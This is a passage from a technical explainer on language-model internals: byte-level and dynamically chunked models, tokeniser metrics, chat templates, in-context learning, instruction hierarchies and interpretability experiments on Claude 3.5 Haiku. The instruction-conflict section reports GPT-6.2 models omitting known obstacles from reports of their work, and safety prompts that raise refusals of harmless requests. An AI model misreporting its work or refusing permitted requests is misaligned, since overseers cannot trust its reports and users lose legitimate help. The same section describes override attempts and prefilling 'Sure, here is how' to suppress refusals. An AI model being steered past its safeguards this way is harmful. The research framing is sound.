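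H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) presented in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns where to divide the text as part of its ordinary training. After a small encoder has processed the bytes, the network compares the vectors at neighbouring positions and computes a boundary score:

pₜ = ½ × (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

Here q and k are trained transformations of the vectors at a position and the position before it, and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. Any score of at least 0.5 starts a new chunk. A cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, so the two bytes stay together, while a cosine of −0.2 gives 0.6, so the second byte starts a new chunk. The main network receives only the vectors at the boundaries, and a decoder then restores the sequence to its full length.

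A yes-or-no boundary is hard to train because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same, so gradient descent gets no signal. H-Net solves this by blending vectors according to each boundary's score. If the score is 0.6, the decoder receives 60% of the new chunk's vector and 40% of the previous output, and training can adjust those proportions smoothly. An extra term in the loss keeps the average chunk near a chosen length. H-Net's chunks averaged 4.5 to 5 bytes, much like a BPE tokeniser's, although the model was not given word boundaries.

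Above a billion weights, H-Net did better than a transformer with a BPE tokeniser given the same computation and training text. A version that groups its chunks into larger chunks matched a BPE transformer twice its size. The advantage was larger in text without spaces between words. On a Chinese test of pronoun understanding, H-Net scored 66.3% and the BPE model 59.9%. Dang and colleagues later improved the training by starting with short chunks and gradually lengthening them. They reported predictions competitive with those of token-based models of up to 1.5 billion weights.

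*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares plain byte models, trained without the grouping, with subword models of up to three billion weights. The clearest difference was in handling letters. The table shows some of the largest models' results on a test called CUTE.

| Task | Subword model | Byte model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spell a real word | 81.8% | 100% |
| Insert letters in a real word | 31.5% | 99.8% |
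| Insert letters in a random string | 95.1% | 100% |
| Swap letters in a real word | 18.0% | 100% |
| Swap letters in a random string | 89.5% | 100% |
| Swap words in a sentence | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 80.8% | 99.9% |

The subword model did far better on random strings than on real words, probably because a tokeniser splits a string like "bdj" into very short pieces, which give the model its letters almost directly. The model could follow instructions to swap things, as the result for words shows, and it could spell most real words, but it struggled to change the letters inside familiar tokens. Both models had practised tasks of this kind in fine-tuning, so an ordinary model might do worse.

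Whether byte or subword models do better in general depends on what the researchers hold equal. The byte models predicted text better when both kinds had the same number of weights, but the subword models did when both had the same amount of training computation. At three billion weights each, the byte models also scored slightly higher on 21 question-answering tasks, with 58.6% against 56.8%. A byte model applies its weights to several times as many positions, so at equal size it does much more computation per sentence. When Wang and colleagues gave the subword models more computation by running text through their layers four times, most of the gap in prediction closed, and these models answered questions better than the plain byte models. Much of the byte models' general advantage therefore comes from extra computation.

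The byte models had two further aids that the subword models in the main comparison lacked. For the first 30% of training, they read and predicted groups of four bytes at once, which let them process more text. They also received extra vectors for common sequences of five to eight bytes, which partly replace a vocabulary. Together, the two aids also improved subword models, but by less. In the main comparison, the subword models led at equal computation even without these aids.

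Wang and colleagues also found that plain byte models learn something like a tokeniser of their own. When a model copied English words written without spaces, attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words. When the researchers averaged the hidden states in groups of about four bytes for seven of the model's 28 layers, its performance hardly changed. The same kind of averaging badly damaged the subword model's performance.

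The long sequences may also take less time to generate than their length suggests, because most bytes inside a word are easy to predict. In a simulation of speculative decoding, a draft model with 200 million weights advanced the text by about 9.5 bytes per pass of the main model, whether the models used bytes or subwords.

### The search for a fair score

Comparing models with different tokenisers requires a common measure of how well they predict text. Loss per token doesn't work, because short tokens are easier to predict and there are more of them. Researchers, including Wang and colleagues, therefore usually divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes:

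bits per byte = tokens per byte × average bits per token

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that this measure isn't neutral either. They consider untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of 256 bytes, each byte takes log₂ 256, or 8 bits. The subword tokeniser that Wang and colleagues used has 49,152 entries, so each token takes about 15.6 bits, but it covers 4.56 bytes on average, which gives 3.4 bits per byte. The subword model scores better because BPE built its vocabulary from real text, so common strings take few tokens and are more probable before any training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the subword models had this advantage, so it can't explain why the byte models did better at equal size.

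Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models with BPE tokenisers had their lowest (best) score on English text at a vocabulary of about 24,000. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and for Chinese the score was still improving at a million. At a vocabulary of 200,000, a tokeniser that allows merges across word boundaries beat ordinary BPE by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

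The trained models were 85 versions of one network, taken from another research project. They had different tokenisers but were trained on the same documents in the same order. If bits per byte measured ability, models with lower values should have higher task scores, and the correlation should be near −1. On four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming, the correlations ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. Noise may explain part of this weakness, since the task scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenisers as between repeated runs.

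But there is also a structural reason. Suppose a model gives the four possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and the first is correct. The correct answer's negative log-probability is −log₂ 0.04, or 4.64 bits. This is the sum of 3.32 bits for writing any of the four answers, which have a total probability of 0.1, and 1.32 bits for picking the right one among them. If a new tokeniser doubled all four probabilities, the sum would fall by one bit, but the model would still choose the same answer. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured both parts in 49 trained models on four tests, each in two formats. In every case, most of the difference between tokenisers was in the part for writing any of the answers, which doesn't affect accuracy.

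Another measure, which Tao and colleagues used in 2024 to choose vocabulary sizes, compares a model's loss with that of a simple model that uses only token frequencies. To support it, they reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which is nearly the same as bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation arose because larger models do better on both measures. After they removed the effect of model size, the correlation fell to 0.057, and different vocabularies scored best on the two measures.

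They also prove that no measure can have all three of these properties:

- For a given tokeniser, only the true probabilities of text get the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, whatever their tokenisers.
- Untrained models get the same score under every tokeniser.

The proof takes two untrained models, A and B, whose tokenisers lead them to give texts different probabilities. Suppose that text follows A's probabilities, and that a third model uses A's tokeniser but copies B's probabilities. The first property implies that A scores better than this copy, because A's probabilities are the true ones. The second implies that the copy scores the same as B. So A scores better than B although both are untrained, which contradicts the third property.

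Bits per byte lacks the third property. A measure of how far each model has improved on its own untrained score would have it but lack the second. Both measures are reasonable, but they measure different things and can rank the same tokenisers differently.

### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all of these models have between a few million and three billion weights. Frontier models are far larger, so any conclusion about them depends on how the effects change with size.

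The cut-off effect shrinks at first as models grow, but it may not disappear. Lesci and colleagues found a gap of about 1 at both 340 million and 850 million weights, which makes a string 2.7 times as probable, rather than 17 times. Subword models' average score on CUTE rose from 69.9% at 200 million weights to 80.8% at three billion, but their score for swapping letters in real words rose only from 4% to 18%.

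Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with Llama 3.2's tokeniser. On altered text, the models with 300 million and one billion weights lost 26% of their accuracy, and the one with seven billion lost 22%. Much larger released models were only modestly more robust, so altered text remains a problem as models grow. Because Altıntaş and colleagues varied the size with only one tokeniser, the experiment doesn't show that the differences between tokenisers persist in larger models. Their inference that the tokeniser matters more than size or training therefore goes too far.

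Baeumel and colleagues' argument about the loss applies to next-token training at any model size, but it doesn't predict how large the effect will be. They cite earlier work on larger released models. It found a separate internal pathway for each digit in models that write a three-digit number as one token, and a single pathway in models that write one digit at a time. This fits their explanation, but those models also differ in other ways. Reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer may change the effect, because the model is no longer trained only to predict the next token.

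Reasoning tokens probably matter most for today's models. A model that writes out its working can get round some of these difficulties, as DeepSeek-R1 did by spelling out "DEEPSEEK". The small models in these experiments mostly had to answer directly, so their results are a better guide to what a tokeniser makes difficult in a single step than to how often a frontier model will fail. Outsiders can't isolate the tokeniser's effect on frontier models by comparing released versions. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had new weights as well as a new tokeniser, so a difference from Opus 4.6 could come from either.

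## Experiments that change the prompt

A prompt experiment changes only the text in the context, not the model's weights. The results are easier to interpret if you know what a model receives when someone types into a chat window.

### A chat as one token sequence

Suppose a developer's system prompt is "Answer in one word" and a user asks for the capital of France. The chat window shows the question and the reply in separate boxes, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. The sequence starts with a marker that opens the system prompt, followed by the developer's four words and a closing marker. The user's question follows, between its own opening and closing markers. The last token is a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the first forward pass predicts the next token, which should be "Paris". When decoding picks the closing marker, the software stops generating and waits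 for the user. If the user then asks about Spain, the software adds the new question between markers, opens another assistant turn and runs the model on the longer sequence.

Templates vary: some have a separate developer role between system and user, and many have a role for tool results. Reasoning models also need markers inside the assistant's turn to separate the working from the answer. System messages can also come in the middle of a conversation, which Anthropic allows with several Claude models. In September 2026 it began testing system messages that reach the model for only one turn, so that repeated reminders don't pile up in the context.

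Nothing in the transformer's design gives any role authority. The attention formula in the first section has no term for roles, and a later position can draw on any earlier token, whoever wrote it. A role marker is a token with an embedding vector like any other, and in a model that has never trained on the template, that vector carries as little information as those of the unused tokens described earlier. Post-training gives the markers their meaning through many example conversations in which the reply obeys the system prompt and answers the user's message instead of continuing it. This training can fail, as when the phrase "see the below" made Claude Opus 5 write more of the user's message.

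A token's role depends on the last marker before it, which may be thousands of tokens back, so the network has to carry that information forward. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, lists several methods for making roles more reliable. One of them, instructional segment embeddings, labels every token directly by adding a vector for its role.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

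A model can learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. After "cold → hot, up → down, wet →", a model will probably write "dry". After "cold → froid, up → haut, wet →", it will probably write "mouillé", the French for "wet". This is called in-context learning, and it became widely known in 2020, when OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

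One explanation involves induction heads, the copying pattern of attention described in the first section. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this measure improved sharply in the same short period that induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models can't form these heads and showed no sharp improvement, but one-layer models modified so that they could form them did. When the researchers switched the heads off in small models, most of the in-context learning disappeared. For large models, their only evidence was that the heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

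Literal copying can't produce "dry" in the example, because the word doesn't appear in the prompt. Some heads may match similar tokens instead of identical ones, but later work suggests that another mechanism is also involved. In 2025 Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with another group of attention heads, whose output encodes the task the examples share. Across 12 models, performance on tasks with a few examples depended mainly on this second group, especially in the larger models. Many heads in this group had been induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step towards a more general ability.

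A different explanation treats in-context learning as inference about which task is in play. Training text includes dictionaries, exams, film reviews and much else, and a model predicts better if it can tell which kind of text it is in. The examples serve as evidence, and Bayes' rule says how to combine them with what was likely beforehand:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

In 2021 Xie and colleagues proved that a perfect next-token predictor would learn from examples in this way if its training text came from a simplified kind of random process. They also saw the behaviour in small networks trained on such text.

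The best-known evidence from real models came in 2022, when Min and colleagues gave 12 models examples with random labels, so that an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy barely fell, which suggests that the models mostly used the examples to identify the task and the set of possible labels. A year later, Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels. Small models kept to the labels' ordinary meanings, while large ones could learn to give the reversed answers. Task inference can explain both results, because consistently reversed labels are evidence of a different task and random labels are not.

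Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extend this account to steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states and has its own section later. Their "belief" is the probability a model gives to a hidden concept c, such as a persona it could adopt. Written as odds, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log [P(c | x) / P(not c | x)] = log [P(c) / P(not c)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | not c)]

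Examples in the prompt x change the last term, the evidence, while steering changes the term before it, the prior. Suppose a persona starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, each example of it multiplies the odds by four, and a steering vector multiplies them by 16. These invented figures give the following probabilities.

| Examples in the prompt | Without steering | With steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
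| 2 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 6 | 80% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 99.9% |

Every example adds the same amount of evidence, but the first two examples raise the probability by less than two percentage points, while the fifth and sixth raise it by 60. Steering moves the whole curve two examples earlier. Bigelow and colleagues found the same pattern in five experiments on personas. Behaviour followed an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated, steering shifted the curve in proportion to its strength, and the effects of examples and steering added together. A developer who tests a prompt with four examples may therefore misjudge how the model will behave with six.

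The shift under steering is more informative than the S-shaped curve, which many kinds of learning produce. It describes the model's behaviour rather than the underlying computation, so it is compatible with the work on attention heads, which could be how the network does the inference. All five experiments concern personas that a model could already adopt, and learning a new skill from the prompt may work differently.

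### Wording, format and order

Details that a person would ignore could strongly affect the output of early language models. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the examples in a prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time, partly because the model tended to repeat the label of the last example. They measured the model's bias towards each label by replacing the test question with "N/A". Correcting for this bias raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, punctuation and capital letters, and found that the accuracy of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights varied by up to 76 percentage points on one task.

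Some of this comes from how researchers scored the answers. A common method compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D right after the question and counts the highest as the answer, without letting the model write anything. If the model would have begun its reply with "The correct answer is", all four letters may have probabilities below 1%, and a change of punctuation can reorder them without affecting what the model would have written. Another method searches the reply for an exact string, so "cloudy" is marked wrong if the answer key says "overcast".

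In 2025 Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. When they had another language model judge whether an answer was right, accuracy varied much less between templates, and the ranking of the models stayed more stable. They concluded that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. The early figures are still useful, because software that reads a model's output is often just as strict as those scoring methods, but a 76-point fall in score doesn't show that the model's knowledge fell by the same amount.

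The newest models still get different results on close variants of a question, even with lenient grading. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, clause order or visual details but keep the same underlying task. The models had no tools or system prompt, and each answered every question six times at its provider's default sampling settings. A language model graded the answers by meaning, and a check with a second model found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might be correct.

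The main score is the probability that a model gets four answers out of four right on every question in a family, 16 in all. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the probability that four drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of these values for its four questions, so a single mistake in 24 answers lowers it from 100% to 33%.

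| Model | Right on one try | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 in a family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

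The best five models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the family score. Some drop is expected, because a model that made independent mistakes 3% of the time would get 16 right in a row only 61% of the time. The leading models do better than that because their mistakes cluster on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, fails about 2% of the questions nearly every time and almost never fails the others.

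Weaker models vary more from one run to the next. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Repeated runs use an identical prompt, so the inconsistent answers reflect sampling and other randomness rather than a change in wording.

Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. A model that lacked the skill for the task should fail all four. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, compared with 11 on the other three questions together. The researchers had checked that the logic was the same in all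 four. Some changes that look trivial to a person evidently make a question harder for most models, rather than each model reacting arbitrarily to wording.

The 86% also overstates how much wording matters in an ordinary text conversation, because errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on families with them. Extra reasoning helped mostly with symbols and calculation. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Refusals also count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's overall score by 4.4 points.

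Some errors do come from how a question is worded. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle even though the question had changed a key detail, or it accepted a false premise. Task inference may explain this, since a famous riddle has a high prior and one altered word is weak evidence against it.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. People also got some of them wrong. Individual volunteers working with pen and paper correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, even though the researchers had removed any that fewer than three out of four people solved. Across the larger set of candidate questions, the volunteers did best on images and worst on logic and calculation, the reverse of the models.

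### When instructions conflict

Instructions in the context can come from different sources, and sometimes no reply can satisfy them all. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives an example in which the system prompt forbids commas and the user asks for a Shakespearean travel plan with at least three commas. An instruction hierarchy is a ranking that settles such conflicts. *IH-Benchmark* distinguishes following the hierarchy from following instructions, because a model may carry out each instruction well on its own and still obey the wrong one when they conflict.

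In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, the user second and tool results last. They split requests into parts and placed them in different roles. They trained the model to satisfy every part when the parts were compatible, and to reply as if a lower-ranked part were absent when it conflicted with a higher one. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was much better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, including kinds of attack that weren't in the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

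The ranking is unreliable in the models that outsiders have tested. On IHEval, a 2025 test with nine tasks, every model did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, word choice and style, which a program can check exactly. Putting an instruction in the system prompt made it more likely to be followed in some models, less likely in others, and made no difference in the rest. This is direct evidence that a role's authority comes only from training.

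The system prompt had more influence on larger Gemma 4 models. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and in the four conflicts the paper studied most closely, it genuinely complied with the system prompt only 13% of the time. These are mostly small or older models, and conflicts over comma use matter less than conflicts over safety, so the figures shouldn't be applied to the frontier models of late 2026.

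Any such rate also depends on how forcefully the system prompt and the user message are worded. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) therefore pairs weak and strong versions of each. A strong system prompt may explicitly tell the model to ignore the user's instructions. The test counts responses that obey one of the two separately from refusals and attempts to satisfy both. It also compares one-turn conflicts with conflicts that persist.

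One remedy is to state the ranking in the prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* tested a guideline that ranked the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above earlier turns and tool results. The guideline alone brought only limited gains. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) instead tested reminders placed after the conflicting message. One version is a general warning to obey the higher-ranked instruction. In another, a separate run of a model looks for a conflict and, if it finds one, writes a specific warning, which the software adds as a new system message.

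Instructions that mention safety raise a further problem, because a model can become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. The terms come from signal detection theory. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and a stricter system prompt raises these figures to 95% and 30%. The usual measure of discriminability converts each rate to a position on the normal curve and takes the difference:

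d′ = z(harmful requests refused) − z(harmless requests refused)

In this invented example, it is 2.12 before the change and 2.17 after, so the model separates the two kinds of request about as well as before but refuses more of both. A test that used only harmful requests would show a large improvement. The prompts in the paper range from vague ones, such as "Respect the instruction hierarchy", to explicit rules that also cover what to do if the model can't resolve a conflict.

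Prompts can still correct a specific habit. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to the summary of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", for example by not mentioning a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

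Training produced the tendency, and text in the context was enough to weaken it. But the corrective instructions are in Codex's prompt and don't change the models' weights, so a developer who builds another product on the same models would need to add similar instructions and test whether they work there.

Attackers also hide instructions in tool results, and system prompts sometimes fail in public products. Later sections cover both.

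### Limits on who may write in the context

A developer's software has traditionally been free to write the text for every role in a template, including the user's and the model's. With a service such as Anthropic's, the model normally has no stored record of earlier requests to draw on, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation history each time. The program can therefore change the user's or the model's earlier messages before sending them.

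A developer can also write the start of the model's next reply, which is called prefilling. This text follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model processes it in the same way as tokens it generated. Starting the reply with an opening brace makes JSON very likely, and starting it with "Sure, here is how" makes a refusal less likely. Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error when a request contains a prefill. Developers who used prefilling to get a particular format can use constrained decoding instead.

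Anthropic has also restricted changes to the text before a model's stored reasoning. When a conversation continues, the developer's program can send back the reasoning from earlier turns so that the model can build on it. Since Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic has checked whether anything before that reasoning has changed, including the system prompt, the list of tools and earlier messages. At first, it rejected altered requests by default only for accounts created on or after 31 August. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, it does so for every account.

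Reasoning from these two models also works only in the account that produced it or one linked to that account. If a conversation moves to any other model, Anthropic's software removes their reasoning before the new model receives the context. A developer can still edit the history by leaving out the stored reasoning, but the model then loses whatever it had worked out.

Long conversations often need shortening, which would normally break the rule. Anthropic is testing a function that replaces earlier messages with a signed summary, and the reasoning in recent turns can stay valid after the replacement. It is also testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its servers for five minutes after the last request, so the developer sends only new messages.

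The restrictions make some research harder. Sinha and colleagues rewrote a model's earlier answers to show that mistakes in its history lead to more mistakes. Nobody can now do that to Fable 5.2 while keeping its later reasoning in place. With an open model, a researcher can still write any part of the sequence, including the reasoning and the markers.

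## Experiments that read and alter a model's internal representations

Researchers who have a model's weights can study what happens between the prompt and the output by reading and altering its hidden states.

### Concepts as directions

Each hidden state in Gemma-3-27B consists of 5,376 numbers. A single number seldom corresponds to anything recognisable. Many experiments suggest that a model instead encodes a concept as a direction, a particular pattern across all the numbers. If the vector v has length 1 and points in the direction for "Texas", the dot product h · v measures how strongly the hidden state h represents Texas. A space of 5,376 dimensions can hold only 5,376 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent far more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, with some interference between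 the concepts.

The effect of a direction is easiest to calculate at the end of the network. Apart from a rescaling step, each logit is the dot product of the final vector and that token's row in the unembedding matrix, so adding a vector there changes each logit by a fixed amount. In the first section's example, suppose the added vector raises the logit of "grey" from 2.0 to 2.1 and that of "overcast" from 1.5 to 2.4. "Overcast" then becomes 1.35 times as likely as "grey" instead of 0.61 times. If researchers add the vector in an earlier layer, the remaining layers may amplify or cancel it, so they have to run the model to measure its effect.

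A quick way to read hidden states is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer as if it were the last one. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) gives the formula for the token it returns at layer l:

token = argmax over t of softmax(Wᵤ · norm(hₗ))

Here Wᵤ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling step. The tokens usually make little sense in the early layers and more sense from the middle layers onwards. One reason may be that early layers are still assembling words from their pieces. A tokeniser can split "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues propose that early layers convert such sequences into representations of whole words.

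The opposite problem arises when a model represents something that no token can express. There is no seahorse emoji, and *llms and the seahorse emoji* notes that a formal proposal for one failed in 2018. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that ChatGPT produced a string of wrong emoji and corrections when users asked for one, while Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation that the network builds a final vector combining "seahorse" and "emoji". The unembedding matrix can only score tokens that exist, so the model outputs a different emoji. This fits how the matrix works, but confirming it would take an experiment that changed the hidden state.

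### Probes, patching and steering

The simplest probe is a classifier that computes softmax(Wh + b) from a hidden state h, with W and b learned from examples. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on 1,000 rhyming couplets to predict the last word of the second line from a hidden state at the end of the first. If a probe succeeds on new couplets, the hidden state contains information about the rhyme.

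A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's later tokens, although counting in twos needs no plan. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, point out that a probe's accuracy also varies with its size, training data and settings, so a powerful probe may itself compute some of what researchers attribute to the model.

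Patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. Ma and Rui ran a model on a couplet whose first line ended in "fright", and again with "fear" in its place. They then repeated the first run but replaced the hidden state at "fright" with the one recorded at "fear". The second line was already begun as "and hoped that", and the model continued it with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". Replacing the hidden state with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced that rhyme. So the output changed because of the content of the patched state, not just because the original state was disturbed.

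When patching has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. The hidden state may be irrelevant, or later positions may get the same information from somewhere else. A successful patch is also ambiguous, since the inserted vector may have an influence that the model's own vector normally lacks.

Steering adds a vector to hidden states instead of replacing them. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, made their vectors from average differences:

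v = 1.5 × (mean of h for lines rhyming with "pain" − mean of h for lines rhyming with "sick")

When they added v at the end of a line about a house of "reddish brick", the model's second line ended in "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". The factor of 1.5 made the effect more consistent. Steering can show that a direction is sufficient to change behaviour, but researchers often use strengths higher than any that occur in normal operation.

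*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that some models stopped and returned to the question after steering had pushed them off topic. In 146 such episodes, a group of internal features was 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in runs without a correction. But models also corrected themselves when the researchers simply placed off-topic text in the reply. The model may therefore be reacting to the off-topic text in its reply, not to the altered hidden states.

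### Attribution graphs

With probes, patching and steering, a researcher needs to know what to look for. Attribution graphs can reveal steps nobody suspected. They start from a transcoder, an extra network that imitates a model's feed-forward network in a more readable form. Hanna and Ameisen describe its two steps:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The first step turns the feed-forward network's input h into a much longer list z, and the second uses z to approximate the network's output. Training pushes nearly all entries of z to zero on any given input, so each non-zero entry, or feature, tends to stand for one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

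They then swap the feed-forward networks for transcoders and calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final logits. The calculation is exact only because they copy the attention weights from the original run and treat them as fixed. They also add error terms, which have no interpretation, to make up the difference between the transcoders and the real network. They draw the result as a graph with features as points and effects as arrows, remove minor features and effects, and group similar features by hand.

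Such a graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the features in that model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. The researchers applied a transcoder with 30 million features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

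Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model produced "Austin". The graph contained both a memorised link between Dallas and Austin and a longer route that worked out the state first. In the longer route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

To test the middle step, the researchers collected the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. They suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for naming a capital made it produce words that weren't capitals. Each group of features therefore had a separate role, and the model computed the state within a single forward pass, without outputting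 it.

The model took similar hidden steps on other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked it which other symptom to check for in a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver results. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't name the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

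Some features work across languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the graphs were active in all three. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. The synonym features had to be set to six times their normal activation, so the edit didn't reproduce what happens on an ordinary request for a synonym.

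The study also examined how the model responds to questions it can't answer. When asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name that sounds invented, Haiku said it couldn't find a record of him. Without the chat template, it continued a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball", as a base model might. In chats, features for being unable to answer were active by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed these default features, and the model answered "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport.

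This arrangement can also explain some false statements. Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the same known-answer features were active, presumably because the name was familiar, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues' theory explains why a model may lack a fact, and the Haiku experiment suggests that it may answer anyway because the name is familiar. This explanation is incomplete, however, because activating features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan.

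Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases from among these successes. Even these graphs capture only a small part of the computation. Because the method takes attention as given, it can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the crucial step. The experiments are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but they don't show how common those mechanisms are.

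### Planning a rhyme

The study's most discussed result concerns how Haiku writes rhyming poetry. The researchers gave the model a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line. A model that chose each word without preparation would only have to find a rhyme at the end of the line.

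Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model to write a different line, ending in "habit". The "rabbit" features had also helped produce the earlier word "like", which set up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the intervention had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" there made the line end in the chosen word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

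The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Outsiders couldn't check the result because Haiku's weights are not public, so several groups looked for planning in open models.

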